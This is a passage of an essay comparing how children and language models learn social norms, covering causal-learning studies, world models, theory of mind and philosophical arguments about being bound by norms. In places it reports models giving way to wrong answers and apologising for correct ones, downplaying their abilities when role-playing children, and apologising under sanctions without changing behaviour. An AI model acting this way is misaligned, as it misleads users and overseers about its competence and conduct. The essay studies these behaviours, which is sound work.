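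The best models no longer fail this way. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), which Gopnik co-wrote, let adults and six models choose their own tests on a similar machine with four objects. When the machine needed two particular objects together, GPT-5 identified both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 trials, compared with 34 of 51 adults. When either object was enough, GPT-5 was right every time, as were 48 of 51 adults. The other five models did worse than the adults on the harder rule, and one solved it only once.

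Samiei and colleagues conclude that even strong models generally lag behind the top human explorers, whom they define as the people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. Efficiency is a better comparison. There were 32 possible explanations, so no strategy could guarantee an answer in fewer than five yes-or-no tests. On the harder rule, the top explorers needed 8.5 tests on average, GPT-5 needed 10.4 when it succeeded, and successful adults in general needed 11.2. The study included no children. In earlier work, children inferred the harder kind of rule more readily than adults, so GPT-5 may still be behind four-year-olds.

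The broader claim that models only pass on what people already know has also become hard to defend. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Nobody had written that result down for a model to retrieve. Gopnik's view is easier to defend as a claim about the physical and social world. A computer can check a proof and so detect a system's mistakes, but no program can check in the same way whether a teapot can substitute for a compass or whether a joke will hurt somebody.

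When asked what would change her mind, Gopnik described a system that explores the external world by itself and revises what it thinks as a result. "Agentic" language models already do part of this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use this feedback to adapt what they do. GPT-5 did this with the machine. However, it was exploring a small world of text to answer a question someone else had set, whereas a toddler exploring a kitchen comes up with her own questions.

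Gopnik's distinction counts against language models less for social norms than for tools. A teapot's shape determines whether it can replace a compass, regardless of what people have written about teapots. But whether one may talk in a cinema depends on what people there do and expect, and their writing is direct evidence of that. A technology for passing on what people think is well suited to learning what they think, but less well suited to noticing that a norm has changed since they wrote or finding out what an unfamiliar group expects.

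### What language leaves out

In *AI and the Limits of Language* (2022), the philosopher Jacob Browning and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that language carries only a small part of human knowledge. People can keep their sentences short because they share much experience and know-how that they never put into words. They concluded that a system trained on language alone, however much of it, would have a shallow understanding and never approach human intelligence. A writer can recommend standing an arm's length from a stranger, for example, but in conversation people adjust by half a step when the other person leans back, and few could describe how they do it.

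Brain research gives this some support. In a symposium report published by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko describes people who have lost most of their language to brain damage but can still reason logically and plan. When healthy people solve a Sudoku in a scanner, the language regions of their brains show little activity. Human thought evidently doesn't depend on language alone. But a network trained on text may learn more than what the language regions do, because being able to solve a Sudoku makes a sentence about it easier to predict.

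In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, then a researcher at Google, argued that language models can learn about the world from text. When he told the model LaMDA that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle and it broke, LaMDA took "it" to mean the bottle. When he said he had dropped a violin on a bowling ball and it broke, LaMDA chose the violin. Word order can't explain both answers, because the broken object comes second in one sentence and first in the other. He points out that the web is full of accounts of things falling and breaking, so it would be odd if a model learned nothing about them.

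He also cites Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf but wrote about colours in detail. She had learned through language to associate pink with a baby's cheek and lilac with faces she had loved and kissed. But she could feel a cheek and kiss a face, so her example shows how far language can extend experience, but not what it can do for a learner that has had none.

Most leading models no longer learn from language alone. Van Duijn and colleagues use the term "large language model" for systems that may also process images and computer code. Browning and LeCun's argument was about systems trained only on text, so it applies directly to fewer and fewer models. Models that learn from images still differ from children, however. In *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024) note that recent models rely on mappings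 between images and text, whereas children learn language by interacting with people through several senses at once.

### Meaning and form

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a more radical objection in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as the marks or sounds of a language, and meaning as the relation between those forms and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form has nothing from which to learn this relation, however much text it is given.

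They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one islander. It manages small talk. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fend it off with a few sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, and cannot work out a useful reply.

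Today's models would give the islander usable advice, because many people have written about bears. Bender and Koller could answer that this only shows how much form a model has absorbed. Agüera y Arcas thinks this objection can no longer be tested. He suggests dropping the idea of fake understanding if no test can distinguish it from real understanding. In his view, statistics amount to understanding in any sense that can be tested.

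Researchers can also look at what a network has learned internally, which is a middle way between testing its answers and defining understanding. Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues did this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a network only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, written as the names of squares. Nobody showed it a board or told it the rules. It learned to propose legal moves, which depend on where all the pieces are.

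The researchers then trained a small program to read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and it succeeded for nearly every square. When they altered the activity to correspond to a different position, the network's proposed moves changed to fit the altered board. The network had learned from form alone a world model, which is an internal representation of how things are that it used for prediction.

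Othello is a small world, though, and the moves completely determine the position. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested a messier case in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), using turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. On ordinary journeys, their networks nearly always proposed legal turns, even though the street map that fitted their outputs contained streets that do not and could not exist. Performance dropped when the researchers forced detours.

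Bender and Koller's claim is too strong if learning about a world from form means building a representation of its structure, but it remains defensible if meaning also requires a speaker with intentions. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* distinguishes how a system learns from what it ends up with. Children don't learn language by reading the internet and predicting each word, but a model that learns this way might still reach a state that resembles an adult's understanding.

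The Manhattan result suggests that a model can give the expected answer about a norm in hundreds of ordinary situations and still represent the reasons for the norm poorly. This weakness would show up in unusual situations, such as a fire alarm during the film.

### Objects, numbers and space

Developmental psychologists use the term core knowledge for the simple principles about objects, actions, number, space and social relations that humans grasp very early in life. For example, an infant expects a toy to still exist when a cloth covers it. Children can't have learned this from sentences, because the knowledge appears before language. Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, argue that models lack core knowledge, and that this explains why they fail at easy tasks after succeeding at hard ones and why a small change to a problem can cause errors.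 Humans build complex skills on simple ones, but models may have acquired the complex skills without the simple ones.

Luo and colleagues base their case mainly on a benchmark that turns classic child-development tasks into images and videos. GPT-4o did nearly as well as people at understanding intentions but failed badly at working out how a scene looks from someone else's position, which children can do by about age three. Larger models were no better at this than smaller ones. Luo and colleagues nonetheless think that the present architecture could acquire core knowledge from suitable training data.

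Video may be suitable data for learning how the physical world works. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Quentin Garrido, Nicolas Ballas and colleagues, including LeCun, reported on a network that learned by predicting missing parts of natural videos. Much as psychologists do with infants, they showed it possible and impossible events and measured which it predicted worse. Its errors were larger when objects vanished or changed shape, so it had learned something like object permanence that nobody had built in. The network wasn't a language model, and multimodal language models did poorly on the same tests. The result is evidence that a learner can gain this kind of knowledge through prediction, given the right input, which weakens the idea that the knowledge must be innate.

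The leading language models of late 2026 are far more reliable than GPT-4o, and *Humanity's First Exam* shows in detail where they still fail. Kelly and colleagues wrote short questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel got wrong and at least three out of four people got right. They then wrote three variants of each, making 136 families of four questions, and gave them to 18 models.

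On a single try, the best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, which requires sixteen correct answers in a row. On this stricter measure, the same five models averaged 86 per cent, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 19 per cent.

Individual human raters answered 91 per cent of the original questions correctly, less than the best models did, even though Kelly and colleagues had discarded the questions that people found hardest. A person who made random errors at that rate would get four questions in a row right about 68 per cent of the time (0.908⁴ ≈ 0.68). Nobody gave people the repeated test, so we don't know whether they are more consistent than this. The exam does not support the idea that the best models are generally worse than people at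 simple things.

The models make different kinds of mistakes from children. Fifty-eight per cent of the questions included an image, but errors of visual perception made up 73 per cent of wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31 per cent of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23 per cent. The table shows how often three models would get all sixteen answers right, by type of question.

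| Model | Mathematics and procedures | Reasoning and language | Space and position | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98% | 89% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98% | 84% | 73% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83% | 83% | 74% | 62% |

The types of question that people found hard tended to be easy for models, and vice versa. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models. Extra reasoning doesn't close the gap. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its score fell by 42 points in mathematics but only 3 in vision, which suggests that most of its visual errors happen before it starts to reason.

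*HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions that people find easy, also reports consistent weaknesses in models' visual perception. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 problems, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing, while three people averaged 96 per cent. The newer models that lead *Humanity's First Exam* may do better.

Language models now rarely make elementary mistakes in text. Luo and colleagues cited GPT-4o getting simple counting questions wrong, but across the 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam*, single-try accuracy on the original mathematical and procedural questions averaged 98 per cent. One old weakness survives in a milder form. In 8 per cent of wrong answers, models answered the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle after Kelly and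 colleagues had changed its key detail. Gopnik would expect this of a technology that passes on what people have said. A model that made the same mistake with social norms might apply the usual rule about phones to a woman calling an ambulance.

### Choosing what to experience

Human babies are helpless for much longer than most young animals, and Rhodri Cusack and colleagues proposed in 2024 that this helps them learn. On their account, infants spend their first months extracting patterns from what they see and hear, before they connect what they have learned to action, and this stage would resemble a model's pre-training.

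*'Helpless' infants are active, goal-directed agents* (Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu, 2025) agrees that infants learn from statistical regularities but denies that they begin as passive observers. Newborns already learn the effects of their own actions. Between two and five months, babies start making sounds to get adults to respond, and the responses help shape their speech. By three months, babies' own experience of reaching for things changes what they predict other people will do. Babies who walk earlier also tend to talk earlier, whereas if a long passive stage were useful, those who started moving early should do worse later.

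Babies also choose what to look at. In a study that the developmental psychologist Rebecca Saxe described at the MIT symposium, 144 babies watched cartoon animals at home while software tracked their gaze. They looked longer at new animals than at familiar ones, in a pattern that matched a mathematical model of efficient exploration.

Samiei and colleagues' experiment with adults suggests that learners benefit from choosing their own tests, even if they could receive the same information without choosing. Some people chose their own tests of the machine, others only watched a recording of somebody else's tests, and a third group proposed tests but then saw the results of another person's. On the harder rule, 69 per cent of those who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45 per cent of the watchers and 12 per cent of the third group. Planning tests didn't help people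 who never saw the results of those tests, and may have confused them.

During pre-training, a model is in the watchers' position. Watching can still work, as the 45 per cent show, and a model watches vastly more than any child does. Agentic models also choose their own actions once developers deploy them, but they mostly lack a baby's range of motives. Zettersten and colleagues point out that infants want to communicate and rarely set out to learn words. That wish to communicate helps to explain why their early words include "bye-bye" and "uh-oh". A child who says "uh-oh" over a dropped cup is already telling someone that things have not gone as they should.

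### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people see, want, know and believe. Bicchieri's normative expectations depend on it. The best-known test comes from a 1983 study by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. A boy puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to another cupboard. Children are asked where he will look for it. Most three-year-olds name the place where the chocolate is now, while most five-year-olds say he will look where he left it.

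Children understand that people can want different things before they understand that people can believe different things. Talking with others matters a great deal to this development. In 1995 the psychologists Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal reported that many deaf children failed false-belief tests well past the age at which hearing children pass them. Researchers later found no such delay in deaf children whose parents signed fluently, so the likely cause is a lack of early conversation.

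LaMDA passed a version of this test in 2022 or earlier. Agüera y Arcas told it that Alice had left her glasses in a drawer and that Bob had secretly moved them under a cushion, and it answered that Alice would look in the drawer. Similar stories appear in many books and articles, so a model might produce the answer from memory. Tomer Ullman tested this possibility in 2023 by changing details of the stories. In one case, a transparent bag of popcorn was labelled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 still predicted that a woman looking at it would believe it held chocolate.

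Language models fail some tests of social understanding for reasons other than a lack of understanding. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched or beat people on tests of false beliefs and indirect requests but did badly at recognising a faux pas. In one story, a visitor tells her friend that the curtains are horrible, unaware that the friend has just bought them. Asked whether the visitor knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply that it couldn't tell from the story. When the researchers asked instead which was more likely, it answered correctly, so it had drawn the inference but avoided committing to it.

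A model's score also depends on the role it is playing. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulate 1,296 children aged one to six. The simulated children got better at false-belief tasks as their stated age rose. A model may therefore answer wrongly because it is accurately imitating someone who would make the same mistake.

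A language model has only read about minds, while a child has dealt with them, but children also learn about minds partly from stories. Raymond Mar, Jennifer Tackett and Chris Moore reported in 2010 that preschoolers who knew more storybooks did better on theory-of-mind tests, even after allowing for age and vocabulary. This is a correlation, and children who already understand minds may simply enjoy stories more. Still, fiction is unusually good material for learning about minds, because a narrator can say outright what a character believes, which real people seldom do.

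It seems arbitrary to discount what a model knows about beliefs because it came from books, but the source matters when it leaves something out. A story tells the reader who saw what, which a person in a room would have to notice for herself. GPT-4o does poorly on other people's viewpoints and well on their intentions, as one would expect if it had learned about minds mainly from text. A child is also corrected by the people she misjudges. If she hides her father's keys for fun, for example, she may learn from his reaction that he doesn't find it funny.

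### Norms about bodies, places and other minds

Some norms require little of this understanding. Following the rule about thank-you notes requires knowing that a gift has arrived and what such notes contain. Norms about touching, staring and personal distance depend on bodies, and norms about queues and reserved seats depend on reading a place correctly. Keeping a surprise party secret requires keeping track of who knows about it. Many norms combine these demands, such as the norm against blocking other people's view in a cinema.

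Suppose a man sits down one metre in front of a small girl. The floor is flat, her eyes are 1.10 metres above it, and the screen is ten metres away from her, with its lower edge at 1.60 metres and its upper edge at 5.60. At the man's seat, a tenth of the way to the screen, her lines of sight to the two edges pass at these heights:

lower edge: 1.10 + (1.60 − 1.10)/10 = 1.15 m  
upper edge: 1.10 + (5.60 − 1.10)/10 = 1.55 m

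The top of the man's head is at 1.35 metres, halfway up the 40 centimetres between those lines, so the girl can't see the lower half of the picture where his head is in the way. A hat that adds 15 centimetres would hide seven-eighths of it. If he takes the hat off and slides down 15 centimetres, he hides only an eighth. If an adult with eyes 15 centimetres higher than the girl's sat there instead, his bare head would hide about a sixth even if he sat up straight. Whether his posture is considerate can therefore depend on who is behind him.

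People in a cinema judge what others can see without doing this sum. The man glances back, sees a small child and slides down in his seat because he has a rough sense of what she can see from hers. The girl's father has to consider what the man is thinking as well as what his daughter can see. If the man hasn't looked round, he probably doesn't know that he is in the way, and a quiet word is enough. But if he has looked straight at her and put his hat back on, the father has reason to be annoyed.

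Given the measurements, a leading language model could do the geometry quickly, and it would very likely recommend the quiet word. It would have more trouble with a photograph of the auditorium, because it would have to judge positions and partly hidden objects, two common sources of error in *Humanity's First Exam*. In a written description, the writer has already done much of that work. Whoever wrote "a tall man in a hat sat down in front of a little girl" had looked at the scene, imagined the girl's view and picked out the details that mattered.

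## Can a system that predicts behaviour be bound by a norm?

A tall man in a cinema may slide down in his seat because he would be embarrassed to learn that he had blocked a child's view. A chatbot that advises him to slide down is not blocking anyone's view, and nobody will glare at it if the advice is bad. Some writers conclude that a language model cannot be bound by a norm, however well it predicts what the norm requires. Others reply that people mostly do what they predict someone like them would do, so following a norm is closely related to predicting behaviour.

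### Conforming and being bound

Browning and LeCun, in *AI Chatbots Don’t Care About Your Social Norms*, put the sceptical case in 2023, soon after Microsoft and Google had added chatbots to their search engines. Users had already seen chatbots call a reporter ugly and declare love to strangers. In Browning and LeCun's view, people avoid most such blunders because a blunder would cost them something. Their argument runs roughly as follows, with a note on which systems each claim about machines concerns:

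1. Being bound by a norm, as opposed to merely conforming to it, means having something at stake in keeping it.
2. People have a lot at stake. Others sanction them for breaches, they feel shame when caught, and they have a reputation to lose.
3. Chatbots produce likely text, which human raters have nudged towards the acceptable, and a small change of prompt can make them offensive or dishonest. (Chatbots of early 2023)
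4. A system that only predicts text has no goals of its own in a conversation, and what other people think of it does not move it. (Any text predictor)
5. Such a system feels no shame. (Any text predictor)
6. Chatbots have no reputation to defend. (Chatbots of early 2023)
7. So chatbots conform to norms, loosely, without being bound by them.

The third premise describes GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT. It explains the word "loosely" in the conclusion, but the rest of the conclusion doesn't depend on that premise, because a model that never said anything offensive could still have nothing at stake.

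Whether a chatbot can have a reputation depends on how developers deploy it, though Browning and LeCun treat the lack of one as inherent to chatbots. A chatbot that starts every conversation afresh can't carry a record from one user to the next. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents that remember past dealings and adapt their behaviour over long periods. People could learn to trust or avoid such an agent. Whether the agent would care about its reputation is a separate question, discussed under the fourth premise.

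That premise fits poorly with Browning and LeCun's complaint, elsewhere in the essay, that a chatbot may apologise for a correct answer if a user tells it the answer is wrong. Such a chatbot does respond to disapproval, and far too readily. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) discusses two experiments on this tendency. In one, Zhu and colleagues asked models questions that they could answer correctly on their own, but first showed them the same wrong answer from several simulated participants. The models often switched to that answer.

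A model might switch its answer because it takes other people's answers as evidence. In the second experiment, Bito and colleagues had six models vote in a simulated meeting on questions with no correct answer. Five conformed more when they had something social to lose, for instance when the ballot was named rather than secret or the vote would count in a performance review.

Anagnou and Salge attribute this to an emulated stake. The people who wrote the training text cared about fitting in, and a model trained on their writing acts as though it did too. Browning and LeCun could accept this and still reply that acting as though one cares is different from caring. The remaining disagreement is then about the first premise and whether a stake has to be felt.

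Their account of trust makes it harder for them to insist that a system must have feelings to be bound by a norm. They write that we hold speakers to account without examining their brains or knowing any psychology, by trusting those who have a record of being reliable and respectful. If a good record is enough for us to trust a stranger, they need a reason why it isn't enough for a machine. They might say that a person's record is a guide to future conduct because people feel shame and fear for their reputations. Feelings would then matter because they cause reliable conduct, and something else might cause it in a machine.

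### Taking criticism

Philosophers have a notion of normative commitment that doesn't start from feelings. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, takes it from the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami. Someone committed to a norm is ready to criticise herself when she falls short of it, or to accept criticism from others, and to try to do better. A woman who checks her phone during a film and is annoyed with herself is committed to the norm she has just broken. A phone with a flat battery complies perfectly and is committed to nothing. Fleig-Goldstein combines the two distinctions like this:

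| | Keeps the norm | Breaks the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Committed to it | Praiseworthy agent | Accountable agent, at first sight to blame |
| Not committed to it | Mere conformance | Incompetent system, not accountable |

Browning and LeCun would put chatbots in the bottom row. To move one up, an engineer would have to know what would count as a commitment in a machine. A tendency to behave in a certain way is not enough, and neither is being prone to develop such a tendency. For example, someone may be prone to getting hooked on social media without thinking that she ought to scroll.

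Fleig-Goldstein doubts that researchers will find commitments by looking inside a model for beliefs about what ought to be done. Programs built to read beliefs from a model's internal activity can fail after changes as simple as adding "not" to a sentence. He proposes a behavioural sign, which he calls meta-reflection. A system has it if, when its limits change, it changes how it approaches a task so that it still does as well as those limits allow. For example, a careful driver who notices she is tired slows down and leaves more room. Fleig-Goldstein argues that this capacity is necessary and sufficient for commitment, and stays neutral on whether commitment also requires inner mental states.

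The condition looks too weak, because a tired pickpocket who switches to easier victims also adapts to his limits, yet he needn't think that he ought to pick pockets. He lacks the readiness to accept criticism, which Bilgrami treated as central and which concerns other people as well as one's own performance.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) discusses a philosophical account on which commitments exist only within a practice where people ask one another for reasons and keep track of who has committed to what. The paper concludes that accountability cannot pass to machines. If commitments depend on such a practice, a model's dispositions alone could not commit it to anything, because others would also have to treat it as answerable to them. But then part of the obstacle is how people treat machines, which could change.

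The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki and his co-authors think that language models' lack of normative attitudes explains many of their other weaknesses, including in understanding others and monitoring their own reasoning. When people say that a friend believes the film starts at eight, they are predicting when she will turn up, but they are also ready to tell her she is wrong if it starts at seven. People hold their own thinking to the same standards. In their view, developers have not given models such attitudes because a machine that had them would have a claim to something like the status of a person, which would make it awkward to use as a tool. They do not attribute the lack to technical difficulty.

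### What makes something an agent

Michael Tomasello, whose theory of shared intentionality traces norms to a sense of "we", describes agents in *Agency and Intentionality* (2025) as feedback control systems. They pursue goals, decide how to pursue them in their current situation, and monitor whether their actions are working. A thermostat meets a crude version of this description. Fleig-Goldstein, who discusses thermostats as a minimal case of agency, points out that people repair a broken thermostat and don't condemn it.

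Agents can be much more complex than that. In *The Evolution of Agency*, Tomasello describes four types of agency that evolved in sequence among the ancestors of humans. Early vertebrates had goal-directed agency, mammals added intentional agency, apes added rational agency, and the first humans added shared agency. *Evolutionary foundations of social identity* explains the last step in terms of feedback. An ape monitors and controls its own behaviour, and people who share a goal also regulate one another, as when two people carrying a table tell each other to lift higher or slow down. Third-party protest, which children begin at about three, extends this regulation to people with whom the child has no joint task.

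Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, suggests that developers who want human-like AI could learn from this history, in which people shared agency before they used language to coordinate it. Developers of language models have worked in nearly the opposite order, starting with language and later adding goals, tools and feedback to make agents. An engineer doesn't have to repeat the order of evolution, so this alone doesn't show that models can't be bound by norms. But the account suggests asking whether a system has a goal, checks its progress and lets its partners regulate it, which are better questions than whether a chatbot feels shame. An agent working with people on a long task may do all of this to some degree, while a chatbot that gives a single reply about cinema manners does none of it.

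### People as pattern completers

Joel Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, question the other half of the contrast. In their 2024 paper, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, they say they will treat humans like AIs and AIs like humans. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) develop the part about humans in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. In their model, a person called Alice is like an actor playing Alice. She works out what Alice is likely to do next, and does it.

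When Alice notices something, it enters her global workspace, a term from neuroscience for the information that is active across the brain at a given moment. Relevant memories join it there. A pattern-completion network, which works much like a language model, then adds to the workspace step by step. Usually it identifies what sort of situation this is and who Alice is in it, and then completes the pattern "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" The answer is her action, and the whole episode goes into memory. Leibo and colleagues use these questions to describe how the mind combines information, and don't suppose that people ask themselves the questions in words.

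In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana on a table. She remembers that she is hungry and that she likes apples, so the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. Small changes to her memory alter the outcome:

- If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save him the apple, she probably eats the banana.
- If she remembers that eating apples is forbidden, she becomes even less likely to eat it. She will also recall the ban whenever she sees an apple, whereas Bob's request only matters today.
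- If there is a plate on the table instead of a banana, she doesn't need to remember that plates are inedible, because that knowledge is part of the network.

Alice never calculates how much she would enjoy each fruit. Her liking for apples is a fact about her that changes the prediction, rather than a quantity she tries to maximise. In this respect the theory differs from Bicchieri's, which rests on conditional preferences. Leibo and colleagues keep expectations in their account but do not take preferences as a starting point. They argue that people acquire preferences partly by inferring from their own past what sort of person they are.

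They also treat weighing costs and benefits as a norm that people learn and apply where others expect it, as in an economics department. They cite a study of Hadza bow makers as evidence that skilled people often work differently. Experts who made effective hunting bows did not know about some of the trade-offs in their design, and most explained their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". The study shows that people can become very good at something by following custom, but not that they do so by completing patterns. Tomasello could read the same remark as evidence of a strong sense of "our way".

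### Implicit norms, explicit norms and sanctions

The ban on apples is an explicit norm, one that people can state in words. Explicit norms influence Alice when she recalls them. Implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, guide people who could not say exactly what the rule is. In the theory, implicit norms reside in the network's connections. Repetition turns explicit norms into implicit ones, so a child who once had to remember to lower her voice indoors eventually does it without thinking.

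If this distinction is right, explicit norms should lose influence when someone has to rehearse a string of digits while making a decision, because the digits take up room in the workspace and interrupt any long chain of reasoning. Implicit norms should keep working. Leibo and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment in which people under mental load stopped rationalising their moral judgements but still made the same judgements. The theory accounts for this result, but so do older theories that divide the mind into a fast system and a slow one. Leibo and colleagues claim to explain the same findings with a single mechanism.

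Language models have counterparts to both kinds of norm. A developer can put a rule in the prompt or change the model's parameters through training, and Leibo and colleagues note that training works more reliably. They also treat a model trained on a large body of a culture's writing as a good stand-in for the network that adults of that culture share. The stand-in is least convincing for implicit norms, since people have trouble putting those into words.

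Sanctions, in this theory, work as information. A sanction is a social signal that reverses which of two actions is more likely. Suppose Alice's phone rings during a film, and that a week earlier she saw other people in the audience scold a man for answering his. Her probabilities might be:

without that memory: answer 0.6, ignore 0.4  
with that memory: answer 0.2, ignore 0.8

Alice changed her behaviour after seeing the man scolded, though the audience hadn't punished her. Leibo and colleagues argue that theories based on individual reward can't easily explain how bystanders learn in this way. They define an action as normative when a widely shared convention of approving or disapproving supports it, and they say that sanctions give norms their binding force. On this definition, a predictor can be bound by a norm, whether or not it feels shame, if those around it sanction it and their sanctions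 change what it does.

They define sensitivity to a convention by a thought experiment in which some fraction of Alice's memories of quiet audiences is replaced with memories of talkative ones. If she is sensitive to the convention, she should become more likely to talk as that fraction grows. Researchers could test this definition more directly on language models than on the people it was meant to describe, because they can easily edit the text a model receives but can't edit a person's memories in this way.

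### How good is the case for pattern completion?

Leibo and colleagues support their theory partly with brain research. Language models that are good at predicting the next word are also good at predicting activity in the brain's language regions, which suggests that those regions predict words too. But the same regions show little activity when people solve a Sudoku, so we may learn little from them about how Alice decides whether to answer her phone.

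The main argument for the theory is that it explains everything reward-based theories explain, with fewer assumptions. But a network trained on human writing already contains a record of what hungry, ashamed and ambitious people do. "Alice is hungry" leads to eating because hungry people in that record eat, so the theory relies on motives reflected in the training data without explaining them. A mechanism that can complete any pattern can also fit almost any behaviour after the fact, so the theory needs to make predictions that could fail.

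One such prediction is that newcomers will adopt a population's norms by observing its sanctions. *Reading the Room* tested something close to this with language models. A newcomer debated difficult exam questions with two other models that followed an invented norm, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". When the newcomer broke the norm, the others withheld their reasoning and replied only "No response." The newcomer mostly failed to learn the norms when it had a record of its last ten debates but no extra components for inferring norms, even if it used a leading model.

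The newcomer did better with the extra components, but it also copied habits of individual members that nobody enforced. The researchers then capped its replies at 200 words and gave the other models long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. The newcomer did not drop the sonnets to save space. When the best-performing model ran the components, the newcomer's accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half. Part of the fall may come from the cap itself, which leaves less room for reasoning. Children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless steps when copying leaves them worse off.

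Leibo and colleagues could reply that the newcomer had little to observe. Everyone else kept the norm, so it never saw another member sanctioned, and it couldn't tell from a refusal to answer what was wrong. Still, the result is awkward for a theory that models people as language models. It also counts against the claim by Zawidzki and colleagues that technical difficulty isn't the reason models lack normative attitudes. Inferring which rule a group enforces is only a first step towards holding it, and researchers who deliberately tried to build a system that could do this had trouble.

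### Setting childhood aside

Leibo and colleagues begin with adults who already have a culture. They say that their approach has less to offer on how a person develops before acquiring one, and that they take no side on nature and nurture. They assume that the network's basic wiring forms in early childhood, while a child learns her first language. This limitation matters very little for simulating how a town comes to disapprove of smoking, because most of the people who smoke or disapprove of it are adults.

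The theory's omission of childhood is a much bigger problem when comparing children with models. Adults might behave like skilled predictors *because*, as children, they cared about their parents' approval and pursued goals with other people. A model trained on adults' writing would then reproduce the results of being bound by norms without ever having been bound itself. The theory can't rule this out because it doesn't cover those early years.

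The gap is clearest with sanctions. According to the theory, people learn from their surroundings which signals count as disapproval. But babies of two or three months become upset when an adult's face goes blank, and they are unlikely to have learned a convention about blank faces. Leibo and colleagues accept that some signals, such as ostracism, may work as sanctions nearly everywhere. If a few sanctions hurt before a child has learned any convention, she could use them to learn the rest, and a text predictor would have no such starting point.

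Another difficulty comes from the sticker experiments, in which young children know that they should share equally but correctly predict that they won't. They evidently distinguish what someone like them does from what is right. A pattern-completion network could also answer these two questions differently, but that doesn't explain why children start, at seven or eight, to do what they think is right.

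The theory's defenders may not mind. The 2024 paper says in a footnote that such talk doesn't describe how humans really are, and that a theory can be judged only by its usefulness. If so, the theory could succeed completely without showing that people are only predictors.

### Feelings or dispositions?

Suppose a woman can no longer feel embarrassment after a brain injury but still keeps quiet at the cinema. When someone points out that her phone is lit, she admits the mistake and puts it away. She leaves it off at the next film and tells her son to do the same. The norm still seems to bind her. In her case, being bound consists in correcting herself and others, even if shame helps produce that behaviour in most people.

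Patients who have lost the capacity for shame could show how large a part feeling plays in human self-correction. If they still correct themselves, feeling is not necessary even in humans. If they can recite the norms and apologise fluently but keep breaking them, human self-correction would seem to depend on feeling. The second result would strengthen Browning and LeCun's case, but it would not settle whether a machine could correct itself without feeling.

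Anagnou and Salge propose the corresponding test for models, which is to make sanctions harsher and measure what the agents do, not what they say. Agents may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to change, then carry on as before. If only the apologies change as the sanctions get harsher, the sanctions don't affect anything the agents have at stake.

This test belongs to a definition of norms that they designed to fit animals and machines as well as people. A norm, for them, meets three conditions:

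- The members of a group behave alike.
- Their reactions to one another keep it that way. This requires that members can affect one another, that each acts as if something is at stake, and that the others can threaten or reward it.
- Similar groups could have settled on a different behaviour.

Researchers check the second condition by taking away the members' means of rewarding and punishing one another and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. The third condition excludes races such as the one between high-speed trading firms. Each firm has to keep up with the others, but every such market ends at the fastest speed technology allows, so no group could have settled on a slower speed.

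A chatbot that tells users not to take calls during a film fails the second condition. It would keep giving this advice even if no one could reward or punish it, because the people who wrote its training text enforced the norm on one another. Anagnou and Salge call this an emulated regularity. Adults also keep many norms when no one is watching, but they belong to a community that once enforced those norms on them and could do so again. Anagnou and Salge accept that post-training with human feedback is a kind of social enforcement, but say that the developer supplies the stake and that the reward ends once the model is in use.

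This supports Browning and LeCun's conclusion about ordinary chatbots without relying on shame, but it also makes the conclusion depend on the model's surroundings. The second condition may hold if developers place the same model among agents or people who can sanction it, and its actions change as a result.

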